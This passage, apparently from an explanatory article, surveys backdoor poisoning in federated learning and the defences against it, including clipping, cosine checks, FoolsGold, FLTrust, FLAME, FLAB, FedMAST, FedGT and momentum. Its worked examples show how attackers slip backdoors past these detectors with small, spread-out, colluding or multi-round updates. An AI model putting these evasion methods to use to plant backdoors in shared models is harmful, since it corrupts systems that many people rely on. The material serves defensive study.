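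The dimension can matter even more for coordinate-wise rules. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that for some kinds of noise, the error of the median and the trimmed mean is √d times larger than the best possible rule's, or 1,000 times larger with a million parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the two rules mainly because they are simple and fast and perform well in low dimensions.

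Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, describe the general problem using δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. In the example, δ is 30s, even though individual updates are 1,000s long. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work better as δ grows. But any such defence must accept some updates for the model to learn, so a backdoor with a small enough δ will pass. They propose combining these defences with further training on a small clean data set, which removes weak backdoors more easily than strong ones.

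### How real updates differ from the example

Heterogeneous data makes the lengths of honest updates vary by far more than the 0.07% in the example, so length is a weaker sign of a backdoor. If a coordinator has to accept updates up to 20% longer than the typical 1,000s, an update with ordinary noise can contain a hidden change with a length of up to 663s.

The noise in real updates is also correlated across parameters. Training changes some combinations of parameters much more than others, so the noise may be concentrated in far fewer than a million directions. This can help the inspector. If the noise were spread over only 100 directions, an honest update would be about 10s long, and a change of 30s would triple its length. But a backdoor that lies along the noisiest directions would be harder to notice than one in a direction with little noise.

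The example leaves out the part that honest updates have in common because the participants are learning the same task. The calculation also doesn't show that moving a model by 3s is enough to plant a backdoor. That depends on the model, the trigger and how strongly honest training counteracts the change.

Evidence from real networks supports the main point. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) describes backdoored models that behave differently from honest models but have similar parameters. Dao and colleagues found that the median and the trimmed mean coped better with a one-off scaled-up attack than with repeated, subtler updates. Krum, however, did worse against the scaled-up updates on CIFAR-10 because they were close to one another. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds that norm-based defences implicitly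 rely on the attacker changing the size of updates, even when their designers claim to assume nothing about the attack.

### Tighter limits and per-layer checks

One response is to lower the limit on an update's length. Sun and colleagues tested this on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 didn't stop it, but adding a little random noise to the clipped updates helped.

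The result is encouraging, but the attack relied on boosting its update, which clipping directly limits. The researchers thought better attacks might exist within the limit, especially over several rounds. If a malicious update is no larger than the honest ones, lowering the limit shrinks them all by about the same factor, so it weakens the honest training about as much as the backdoor.

A limit can be tighter if it ignores the part that all updates have in common. In centred clipping, which Yue and colleagues describe, the coordinator keeps a reference $\bar{m}$ based on earlier rounds and limits each update m's distance from it to a radius ρ:

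$$\bar{m} + \min\left(1,\ \frac{\rho}{\|m-\bar{m}\|}\right)(m-\bar{m})$$

Suppose the common part is 2,000s long and the noise 1,000s, so a whole update is about 2,236s long. If the reference matches the common part, the coordinator can set ρ near 1,000s instead of 2,236s. The tighter limit leaves less room for a large malicious change, but a malicious change of 30s still adds only 0.45s to the distance.

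Yue and colleagues also describe Balance, a defence that computes a reference update from root data and rejects updates too far from it. The permitted distance is a multiple of the reference update's length, and the multiple shrinks as training continues. Noise in the reference limits how small the multiple can get. If the updates have no common part, as in the original example, an honest update is 1,414s from a reference update that is 1,000s long, so a multiple below about 1.4 would reject nearly every honest update.

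Measuring each layer of the network separately can reveal much smaller changes than measuring the whole update. Suppose the million parameters form 100 layers of 10,000. Honest noise gives each layer's part of the update a length of about 100s, again with a standard deviation of 0.7s. If the entire 30s change, which was almost invisible in the length of the whole update, is in one layer, that layer's length rises to 104.4s, more than 6 standard deviations above normal.

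If the change is spread evenly over all 100 layers, each layer receives 3s and grows by only 0.045s. Per-layer checks therefore work well against concentrated backdoors but hardly at all against evenly spread ones. They also produce more false alarms. With 100 independent checks at 2 standard deviations, almost every honest update would fail at least one. Widening the limit to 4 standard deviations would reduce this to fewer than 1% of honest updates, and the concentrated change would still usually stand out.

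Bulyan applies a similar idea to individual parameters. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the rule first uses Krum or another robust rule to select n − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then drops the 2f selected values farthest from the median and averages the rest. With 20 updates and f = 2, it selects 16 updates and averages 12 values per parameter. An update with one extreme parameter might pass the distance check, but the second step would remove that value. Bulyan would usually keep a change of 0.03s in every parameter.

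### Honest participants with unusual data

Tighter limits affect honest participants too. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a limit of 2 would have clipped up to about 10% of honest updates in most rounds. The participants who sent those updates may have more data than others, or handwriting that the model doesn't yet recognise well. In the two-parameter example, D has the longest update and the highest Krum score of the honest participants, so a slightly stricter setting removes it along with E.

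The rules can even exclude a large minority. Bareilles and colleagues use two groups of nearly equal size to show how far Krum's result can be from the average. With ten honest participants, six might submit 0 for some parameter and four submit 1, because only those four have data that depends on it. If their updates are otherwise identical, the average is 0.4, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 0, so the model would learn nothing from the four. Multi-Krum would lose less if it kept nine updates, because it would return 0.33.

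The guarantees don't rule this out. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues assume that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, so their updates differ only by chance. Bareilles and colleagues allow the data to differ between participants, but their error bound grows with the spread of the honest updates.

Excluding unusual updates can also make a backdoor last longer. Sun and colleagues gave some honest participants correctly labelled examples of the sevens the attacker was targeting, and noted that training on these could correct the model. If the people who have such examples also have unusual handwriting, a strict limit may shorten or reject their updates.

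## Checking direction, clusters and history

Shortening an update to pass a length check doesn't change its direction. Several detectors therefore check an update's direction, its similarity to other updates, or how it compares with the same participant's earlier ones. Each relies on some difference between honest and malicious participants, so it fails when an attacker doesn't show that difference or an honest participant does.

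### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of whether two updates point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two updates parameter by parameter and adds up the products. The cosine is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Making an update ten times longer doesn't change the cosine.

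Suppose a model has three parameters, and the third controls how strongly the model associates racing stripes with cars. The coordinator compares each update with a reference, (4, 3, 0), which could come from root data or from earlier rounds.

| Participant | Update | Length | Cosine with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary data | (3, 4, 0) | 5.0 | 0.96 |
| Honest, many striped cars | (1, 2, 2) | 3.0 | 0.67 |
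| Malicious | (4, 3, −1) | 5.1 | 0.98 |

The malicious update matches the reference on the main task and slightly weakens the link between stripes and cars. It has the highest cosine of the three. The update from the honest participant with rare data has the lowest, although it is the only one that would counteract the backdoor. A detector that rejects cosines below 0.7 would remove this update and keep the malicious one. The average change to the third parameter would then be −0.5, compared with +0.33 if the coordinator kept all three.

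Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLAB* that honest updates trained on heterogeneous data tend to have low cosine similarity with one another, which makes an unusual cosine weaker evidence of an attack.

High cosines are no more reassuring. In the earlier example with a million parameters, suppose all updates share a common part of length 2,000s and each also has noise of length 1,000s. Two honest updates then have a cosine of about 0.8. A hidden change of 30s at right angles to the common part lowers this by about 0.00007, which is less than the variation of about 0.0003 that noise alone causes between pairs of honest updates.

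### FoolsGold: participants who are too alike

One attacker can join the training under many accounts, called sybils. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit. When two sybils joined with images of 1s labelled as 7s, the final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

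Their defence, FoolsGold, treats a high cosine as the warning sign, on the assumption that sybils share a goal and so resemble one another more than honest participants do. The coordinator computes a weight for each participant in four steps.

1. It adds up all the updates the participant has submitted so far. Two sybils may differ within a round because they train on random batches, but much of that difference cancels out in the sum.
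2. It computes the cosine $c_{ij}$ between the sums of every pair of participants. For deep networks, it uses only the output layer. The highest cosine for participant i is $v_i$.
3. It makes an allowance for honest participants who happen to resemble a sybil. If $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. It sets $\alpha_i = 1-\max_j c_{ij}$, divides every α by the largest one, and converts the results into weights between 0 and 1:

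$$\text{weight}_i=\kappa\left[\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right]$$

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. With κ = 1, an α below about 0.38 gives a weight of 0, and an α above about 0.62 gives a weight of 1.

For example, suppose two sybils have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and an honest participant has a cosine of 0.3 with each of them. Step 3 reduces the honest participant's 0.3 to 0.1, so its α is 0.9, while each sybil's is 0.1. After the division these become 1 and 0.11, and the final weights are 1 for the honest participant and 0 for each sybil.

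FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority. Fung and colleagues report that it stopped 990 sybils facing ten honest participants. It performed worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. Judging by its formulas, it could even favour a lone attacker when honest participants have similar data. If the honest participants' updates have cosines of 0.9 with one another and 0.5 with the attacker's, their α is 0.1 and the attacker's is 0.72. After the division and conversion, the attacker has a weight of 1 and every honest participant a weight of 0. When Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with similar honest data, they used five sybils, whose updates were still more alike than the honest participants' were, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time.

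Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence against small numbers of attackers. In one test, FoolsGold and Multi-Krum together stopped five sybils and a separate lone attacker, which neither could do alone. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the rule and controls enough sybils can defeat it. Most of their tests used wrong labels without a trigger, so the results are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

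### FLTrust: agreement with root data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the coordinator a reference of its own. In each round, the coordinator trains the current model on root data, typically 100 examples in their experiments, to produce an update $g_0$. Each participant's update $g_i$ receives a trust score, which is its cosine with $g_0$, or 0 if the cosine is negative. The coordinator then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust:

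$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i,\qquad T_i=\max(0,\cos(g_i,g_0))$$

FLTrust assumes that an honest update points in roughly the same direction as one trained on root data. In the three-parameter example, the trust scores are 0.96, 0.67 and 0.98. With equal weights, the rescaled updates would change the third parameter by +0.78. Weighting them by trust score reduces this to +0.48, which helps the attacker at the expense of the honest participant with striped cars.

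Because FLTrust compares updates with the reference, malicious participants can't defeat it by outnumbering honest ones. With 20% of participants malicious, Cao and colleagues measured attack success rates of at most 3% on six data sets. On one version of a digit data set, the rate stayed close to zero with up to 95% of participants malicious. However, these attackers multiplied their updates by the number of participants, and FLTrust's rescaling completely cancels that multiplication. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the rule, but that attacker tried to raise the model's general error rate instead of planting a backdoor.

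Unrepresentative root data can make an FLTrust model highly inaccurate. When Cao and colleagues took 80% of the CIFAR-10 root images from one class, the model misclassified 90% of test images even without an attack, compared with 18% for balanced root data. With the same skewed root data, the backdoor attack had a success rate of 0%, which shows why clean accuracy should be checked before trusting a low attack success rate. The researchers also warn that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root data.

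Their mathematical guarantee holds for any number of malicious participants, but it assumes that every participant's data and the root data come from the same distribution. It also requires the model's error to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards from a single lowest point, which is generally untrue of neural networks. The guarantee limits only the distance between the trained model and the best one, and a model within that distance could still contain a backdoor.

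### FLAME: the largest cluster

*FLAME* (2021) needs no root data. It assumes that most participants are honest and that their updates form one group, which it finds with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. HDBSCAN connects all the updates in a tree with the smallest possible total distance, then splits the tree into smaller and smaller groups. FLAME considers only groups that contain more than half of the updates, or at least six in a round of ten. It keeps the one with the most even density and treats the updates outside it as noise.

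The coordinator then clips the remaining updates, averages them and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that got through. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) ran FLAME with the distance between two updates defined as one minus their cosine similarity. They set the clipping limit to the median length of all updates in the round and added noise to each parameter with a standard deviation of 0.001 times that limit.

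Like Krum, FLAME can exclude a large minority of honest participants with unusual data. It can also select a malicious majority. An attacker with 30 of 100 participants holds at least six places in a round of ten about 4% of the time, as calculated earlier. In those rounds, FLAME may treat the malicious updates as the cluster and the honest ones as noise. The attacker may need fewer than six places, because four nearly identical malicious updates and their two nearest honest neighbours also make a group of six.

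A backdoored update that resembles honest ones falls into their cluster, so only clipping and noise can stop it. In the original million-parameter example without a common part, the malicious update is hardly longer than the median of about 1,000s, so clipping barely changes it. The backdoor moves the average by 3s along its direction, while the added noise has a standard deviation of s in that direction, as it does in each parameter. If the attacker took part in 100 rounds and honest training did not counteract the backdoor, the shifts would add up to 300s, but the noise along the same direction would grow only to about 10s. Stronger noise would hide more of the backdoor, but the added noise already has a total length of 1,000s over the whole model, about three times that of the honest noise left after averaging ten updates.

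### AlignIns and signs

AlignIns measures each update's overall direction and the fraction of its most significant parameters that have the same sign as in most other updates. Subramanian and colleagues used the top 30% of parameters in their tests. AlignIns removes updates whose scores are unusual for the round and clips the rest to their median length.

Counting signs adds information because a few large values can dominate a cosine, while every significant parameter counts equally in r/k. The check assumes that honest participants mostly agree on which significant parameters should rise and which should fall, but a participant with rare data may have good reason to disagree.

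A malicious change can also leave the signs intact. In the million-parameter example, the largest 30% of values in magnitude are all more than about 1.04s from zero. A backdoor that adds only 0.03s to each parameter can't change any of their signs.

### Anomalies in small fragments

Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, argue that a single measurement of a whole update is too coarse. Their detector, ARIBA, subtracts the round's average update from each one and cuts the result into fragments. In an image model, a fragment is one of the small filters in a convolutional layer, which respond to local patterns in an image. ARIBA measures how unusual each fragment M is by its Mahalanobis distance from the average fragment $\bar M$:

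$$d=\sqrt{(M-\bar M)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(M-\bar M)}$$

The matrix Σ describes how much fragments vary in each direction. A shift of 3 counts as a distance of 3 along a direction where fragments typically vary by 1, but only 0.3 where they vary by 10. This makes the detector more sensitive in directions where fragments vary little, and a backdoor should be easier to notice there.

Small fragments make the calculation possible. With ten participants and 64 filters of nine values each, the coordinator has 640 examples from which to estimate a 9 × 9 matrix. If it used whole updates with a million parameters, the matrix would have a million rows, and the coordinator would have only ten examples from which to estimate it.

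The coordinator must also estimate the number of malicious participants, $\tilde k$. With m fragments per participant, ARIBA marks the $\tilde k m$ most distant fragments and removes the $\tilde k$ participants with the most marks. In this example, with $\tilde k$ = 1, it marks 64 fragments, an average of 6.4 per participant. Even if every participant were honest, it would still mark 64 fragments and remove one participant.

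Mi and colleagues assume that honest participants have roughly similar data, so an honest person with unusual photographs may collect many marks. A backdoor spread evenly across the parameters may add very few, because a change of 0.03s per parameter shifts a nine-value fragment by only 0.09s, compared with ordinary noise of about 3s.

### DeepSight, FLAB and the training labels

DeepSight inspects a submitted model for signs of what its participant trained on. Poisoned training data should leave a recognisable pattern, perhaps because one answer appears in it unusually often. FLAB looks for such a pattern in the bias terms of the last layer, a very small part of the update. Each class has one bias term, and a higher value makes the model more likely to choose that class on every input.

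A short calculation shows why the biases contain information about labels. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient for class m in one training step is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_m}=\bar p_m-q_m$$

where $\bar p_m$ is the average probability the model gives to class m and $q_m$ is the share of the training examples with that label. Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, and 40% of a participant's examples have the label "bird". The gradient for birds is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. If the remaining examples are evenly divided, every other class has a gradient of about +0.03. FLAB's score is the gap between the lowest value and the median of the others:

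$$d=|\min(b)-\text{median}(b\setminus\min(b))|$$

Here b stands for the bias values in the update, and the score is 0.33. FLAB uses these scores to pick out suspicious updates, finds the label that occurs most often among them, and treats it as the attacker's target. It then removes every update that points to this label. Wang and colleagues report that this works even when more than 80% of participants are malicious, since a larger group of attackers makes the shared target more obvious.

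The method assumes that the attackers share a target label and train on it unusually often. An honest birdwatcher whose photographs are 40% birds would also score 0.33 in the example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure every removed update is malicious. DeepSight can face a similar difficulty with honest participants whose data is narrow.

The birdwatcher's score falls as training continues. Once the model recognises the photographs, its average probability for birds also approaches 40%, and the gradient approaches zero. An attacker's triggered images still produce a large gradient at this point, because the model doesn't yet give the answer the attacker wants. Once the shared model learns the backdoor, its predictions match the attacker's labels too, and the large gradient disappears. According to this formula, a label-based detector is most likely to succeed before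 the model learns the backdoor.

### FLDetector: a participant's own past

A participant with rare data may differ from everyone else in much the same way every time. FLDetector therefore uses past behaviour to predict a participant's update and looks for large differences between the prediction and the actual submission. In its simplest form, such a check computes

$$e_{i,t}=\|\Delta_{i,t}-\hat\Delta_{i,t}\|$$

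where $\hat\Delta_{i,t}$ is the predicted update and $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the actual one. The assumption is that honest participants are more predictable than malicious ones. An honest phone owner who moves to another country may suddenly become unpredictable, whereas an attacker who has trained on the same poisoned data since the first round may be very consistent.

The check also needs a history of each person's updates. In the handwriting experiments, random selection would pick each person about once every 113 rounds, so collecting five updates from one person would take about 560 rounds. In the Reddit experiment, it would take 4,000. The shared model changes a lot in that time, which makes old updates less useful for predicting new ones. An attacker who can rejoin under a new identity can also discard an incriminating history.

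### FedMAST: several signals at once

Pan and Tang give a general reason why all these detectors are vulnerable. An attacker who knows the fixed statistic a detector checks can train a backdoored model with that statistic as a constraint. Subramanian and colleagues propose making the attacker satisfy many such constraints at once. They argue that hiding a backdoor from one measurement tends to make it show up in another.

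Their detector, FedMAST, calculates 22 features of each update, including its length, its direction and the way it is distributed over the network's layers. It expresses each feature x as a distance from the round's median:

$$z=\frac{x-\text{median}}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the values are normally distributed. FedMAST then applies three tests.

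- The round test divides the features into five families and averages the two most unusual ones in each. The highest average is the score.
- The pair test combines features that should be consistent with each other, using $\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$. One of its four pairs matches an update's direction with the pattern of changes in the output layer. Two features that are each 2.5 units from normal give a score of 3.5.
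- The history test compares the features with those of updates accepted in earlier rounds.

FedMAST flags an update that fails at least two of these tests. A separate check looks for a slow drift in individual participants. It treats the change to a layer as a matrix and calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the change belongs to each of several independent patterns. If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the largest pattern accounts for 80% of their total. If they are 4, 3 and 3, it accounts for 40%. The drift score s goes up when a participant's changes are more evenly spread than usual for the round, and down when they are more concentrated. FedMAST keeps a running average for each participant:

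$$D_{\text{new}}=0.7\,D_{\text{old}}+0.3\,s$$

In the long run, this shrinks independent random variation to about 42% of its original size but leaves a constant bias at full size. The check starts after a participant's fifth appearance.

If a round contains no warning signs, the coordinator averages the accepted updates. Otherwise it uses their coordinate-wise median and keeps the round out of the history.

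Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten per round, and a small model of about 270,000 parameters. They report an average attack success rate of 1.51% over complete 200-round runs, and a lower rate than the competing defence in all nine comparisons. These comparisons include only six separate results for FedMAST, one per attack, because some attacks were compared against two other defences. The spread they give for each result describes variation between rounds, not between repeated experiments.

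| Attack | Malicious updates per round | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected | Attack success rate, last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale | 1 | 3.5% | 16.3% | 2.63% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0% | 10.4% | 1.10% |
| BC-Layers | 1 | 0% | 15.4% | 1.01% |
| LGA | 3 | 7.7% | 23.8% | 1.61% |
| DBA | 4 | 0% | 4.2% | 0.93% |
| 3DFed | 3 | 0% | 9.8% | 1.17% |

In the same experiments, LGA, DBA and 3DFed each had attack success rates of at least 85% against both FLAME and AlignIns. FedMAST therefore did much better than either defence in these runs, although its designers also chose and configured the competing defences.

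FedMAST also rejects updates from honest participants. In the BC-Layers run, it rejected one malicious update and about 1.4 honest ones per round. Across the six runs, five participants submitted 6.5% of the honest updates but accounted for a third of the honest updates rejected. FedMAST rejected their updates 69% of the time. A similar group in a run with more heterogeneous data had much the same mix of labels as everyone else, so unusual labels alone don't explain the rejections.

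Part of the false alarm rate may come from the threshold for drift. FedMAST flags participants whose drift scores are above both the 85th percentile and a fixed minimum, so it can flag up to 15% of them even if everyone is honest. If 15 of 100 participants are flagged, about 80% of rounds with ten participants would include at least one of them and trigger the switch to the median. In the experiments, FedMAST used the median in 56% to 100% of the rounds with an attacker. The low attack success rates therefore reflect the use of the median as well as the detection of malicious updates.

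The main experiments also gave FedMAST a history of 50 rounds without attacks. FedMAST can start without this history. In a test with no history and an attacker present from the beginning, it accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the attack success rate reached about 20%. It rejected all 98 malicious updates after that.

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST against an attacker who knew its design. They built an attack called CovertLayers to reduce the signs that FedMAST looks for, but they assumed that the attacker couldn't see the current honest updates, the thresholds or the stored history. FedMAST rejected every malicious update, and the attack success rate was 0.95% over the last 100 rounds, compared with 26% against FLAME.

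This was a fairly weak test, because CovertLayers was easy to detect. The round, pair and history tests each flagged at least 99.8% of its updates. LGA, an existing attack that wasn't designed against FedMAST, was much harder to detect. Those three tests each flagged less than 2% of its updates, and only the drift check caught most of them. Without that check, the detection rate for LGA fell to 30% and the attack success rate rose to 24%. The researchers left two problems for future work: attackers who optimise directly against the drift record, and participants who return under new identities.

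## When the backdoor is spread over many participants or rounds

Most of the detectors described so far check one update at a time or compare the updates from one round. Several updates that each look ordinary can also combine to create a backdoor.

A behaviour can appear in the combined model even if no single update produces it. Suppose a network's response to a trigger is the product of two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. One participant's update raises a by 10, and another's raises b by 10. An inspector who adds either update alone to a copy of the model gets a response of 10 × 0 = 0. If the coordinator averages these two updates with eight that leave a and b unchanged, both parameters rise to 1, and the response becomes 1 × 1 = 1. Real networks multiply parameters in this way from one layer to the next.

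Contributions that simply add up are also hard to notice. In the million-parameter example, a hidden change of 30s made one malicious update 0.45s longer. If three participants each contribute 10s in the same direction, the average moves just as far, but each update is only 0.05s longer. An inspector who flags lengths more than 2 standard deviations from normal would flag these updates 4.6% of the time, the same rate as for honest ones. Comparing the three updates with one another doesn't help either, because the shared change raises their cosine similarity by only 0.0001, while chance alone makes it vary by about 0.001.

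### Who contributed to the total

An inspector who sees only the sum of the updates cannot tell whether one participant added a change of 30s, three added 10s each, or ten added 3s each. The total can be the same in all three cases, so no calculation on it can distinguish them.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) recovers some of this information by running secure aggregation in overlapping groups. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 4 form one group, and 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only the first group's combined model looks malicious, participant 2 is probably innocent, because it would have affected both groups, and the suspects are 1 and 4. If both groups look malicious, participant 2 could be the only culprit, or each group could contain a different one. Adding more groups narrows the possibilities.

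In the FedGT experiments, 15 participants formed eight overlapping groups of four, and the coordinator tested each group's model on 100 clean images. When five participants labelled horses as deer, the undefended model made this mistake for 38% of horses. One version of FedGT reduced this to 5%, and another to 19%. The version that reached 5% also removed honest participants, and its overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 80.5% for a coordinator who knew the culprits in advance. Participants had only the privacy that comes from summing four participants' updates.

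These attackers used wrong labels without a trigger, so the coordinator could find them by checking how well each group's model recognised horses. A group model with a triggered backdoor would pass this check. The method also relies on each culprit affecting every group it belongs to. If a behaviour needs contributions from two participants, as in the example with a and b, a group with only one of them may look clean. If every group contains a culprit, every test can be positive, and FedGT then flags everyone.

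### Small shifts that add up

An attacker can also spread a backdoor over many rounds. If the 3s shift from the million-parameter example recurs in every round and nothing counteracts it, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

| Rounds | Total shift | Noise in the same direction | Effect on the length of the total change, in standard deviations |
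|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3s | 0.3s | 0.06 |
| 5 | 15s | 0.7s | 0.3 |
| 20 | 60s | 1.4s | 1.3 |
| 100 | 300s | 3.2s | 6.4 |

After 20 rounds, the shift is more than 40 times the noise in its own direction. An inspector without the trigger still doesn't know that direction, and the shift increases the length of the total change by only 1.3 standard deviations. By 100 rounds, the length would reveal the shift in this idealised example. In real training, though, learning also moves the model a long way, and nobody can predict how far to within a fraction of a percent.

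Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this weakness affects a wide class of aggregation rules. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean treat each round separately, so they would give the same result if someone shuffled the participants' names between rounds. For any such rule, there are training problems on which a persistent attacker keeps the model's error above a level of order

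$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training lasts. Here δ is the malicious share of participants, σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. The proof is about attackers who stop the model from reaching that point, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, unsolved problem. The way small shifts accumulate is the same in both cases.

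Their remedy is to average each participant's updates over time before combining them. Honest participants do this themselves by sending a running average, called momentum:

$$m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}+\beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is participant i's new contribution, and a β of 0.95 averages over roughly the last 20. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, momentum generally helped every aggregation rule against attacks on accuracy.

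A participant's past updates make a hidden change easier to detect. In the million-parameter example, taking the plain average of 20 updates from the malicious participant reduces the length of the noise from 1,000s to 224s, but the hidden change still has length 30s. This change makes the average about 2s longer. The standard deviation of the average's length is only 0.16s, so the increase is almost 13 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for a single update.

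Averaging each participant's updates over time only works if the differences between honest participants cancel out. An honest participant with unusual data may pull the model in the same direction every time, and its average would look just as suspicious as an attacker's. Like FLDetector, the method needs a long history. If the coordinator picks ten of 100 participants each round, collecting 20 updates from each takes about 200 rounds.

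The malicious participants must also stay the same from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different participants can be malicious in each round, their negative result also applies to rules with a memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) illustrates this by simulating three participants who use momentum. Training drifted away from the best solution when the malicious role passed from one participant to another. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which random selection gives malicious participants most of the places in a round. It uses information from earlier rounds to keep an honest majority in every aggregation. None of this work tests whether momentum exposes a backdoor.

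### How honest training erases a backdoor

Shifts don't add up indefinitely if honest updates push back. Suppose honest training removes a fixed share c of the accumulated shift in each round. The shift then follows

$$x_{t+1}=(1-c)\,x_t+3s$$

and levels off at 3s/c. If c is 5%, the shift reaches 38s after 20 rounds instead of 60s, and never exceeds 60s. Once the attacker stops, half of the shift disappears in about 14 rounds. If c is 20%, the shift levels off at just 15s.

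*Neurotoxin* (2022) explains how later rounds erase a backdoor, using the example of a single parameter that the attacker has raised. If honest participants also use this parameter, any later round may lower it again, so the chance that the backdoor survives falls with every round. If training on honest data doesn't change the parameter, the backdoor can last much longer. A backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered fairly poor still worked more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update.

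Lian and colleagues measured how well backdoors survived 100 rounds of honest training. In one CIFAR-10 network, the attack success rate fell from 87% to 53%, but in a simple digit classifier it fell only from 99.3% to 97.5%. A coordinator that removes the attacker therefore can't assume the backdoor will fade. Of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 didn't measure success after the attack ended.

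### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

Those 19 studies concern attacks by several participants working together. In the best-known version, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each participant trains on a different piece of the trigger, such as one of four small bars of pixels. The paper that introduced DBA reported that four attackers with one piece each did better than one attacker with the whole trigger and were harder to detect.

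That comparison changed both the trigger and the number of attackers. Four attackers submit more malicious updates than one, so they might have done just as well if they had all used the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies had tested this. They also examined 15 later papers that used DBA to test new attacks or defences. Four of those papers didn't report how many participants carried out the attack, and eight didn't say whether the attackers joined every round or were selected at random.

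Lian and colleagues therefore ran 875 training runs that separated the two changes. The main comparison had three versions:

- One attacker used the whole trigger.
- Four attackers each used the whole trigger.
- Four attackers each used one piece.

All three used the same participant data and selection order. There were 100 participants with heterogeneous data, and ten were selected per round. The models classified digits, clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images. The researchers repeated each configuration with five random seeds.

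Adding attackers who used the whole trigger raised the attack success rate in every seed of every configuration measured. The average increase ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, and the largest increases came with 14 attackers instead of four. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. In one CIFAR-10 network, for example, the success rate was 52% with one attacker, 87% with four using the whole trigger, and 86% with four using pieces of it.

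In some small networks, splitting the trigger initially reduced the attack's success by more than 50 points, but the researchers had tuned the training settings for attackers using the whole trigger. The drop disappeared when they retested the original trigger design with the best settings for each version.

The number of malicious updates seems to matter more than the number of people who send them. In a separate test modelled on the original DBA experiment, one attacker who submitted four updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers who submitted one each. An evaluation should therefore report how many malicious updates were submitted, as well as what share of participants were malicious. If 4% of participants are malicious, they could submit a handful of updates or hundreds, depending on how the coordinator selects participants.

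On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all accepted a smaller share of the updates trained on pieces of the trigger than of those trained on the whole trigger. This contradicts the idea that split updates evade detection because each contains less of the trigger. However, the attackers didn't coordinate the numbers in their updates to avoid detection, and Lian and colleagues note that checks on the combined model are largely untested against attackers who do.

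The experiments cover pixel triggers in image classifiers, and all the results on splitting and adding attackers come from plain averaging without a defence. Five seeds are too few for a single comparison to reach conventional significance, because the two-sided p-value is 0.0625 even if all five agree. The effect of adding attackers is still convincing because it appeared in all 30 comparisons. The effect of splitting is smaller and less certain, and its sign varied with the trigger's design.

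### Testing each piece of the trigger

Splitting the trigger did change what the model learned. If the pieces worked only in combination, like a and b in the opening example, the model would ignore any single piece. Lian and colleagues looked for models in which the whole trigger worked at least 80% of the time and every smaller combination at most 20%, but found none.

Models trained on pieces of the trigger learned several triggers that each worked fairly well alone. The most effective piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. If the whole trigger works 90% of the time, that piece would work about 77% of the time in models trained on pieces and 17% in models trained on the whole trigger. In 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone worked at least 80% of the time.

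This makes sense because each attacker trained the model to respond to a single bar of pixels, without any examples in which the other bars were also necessary.

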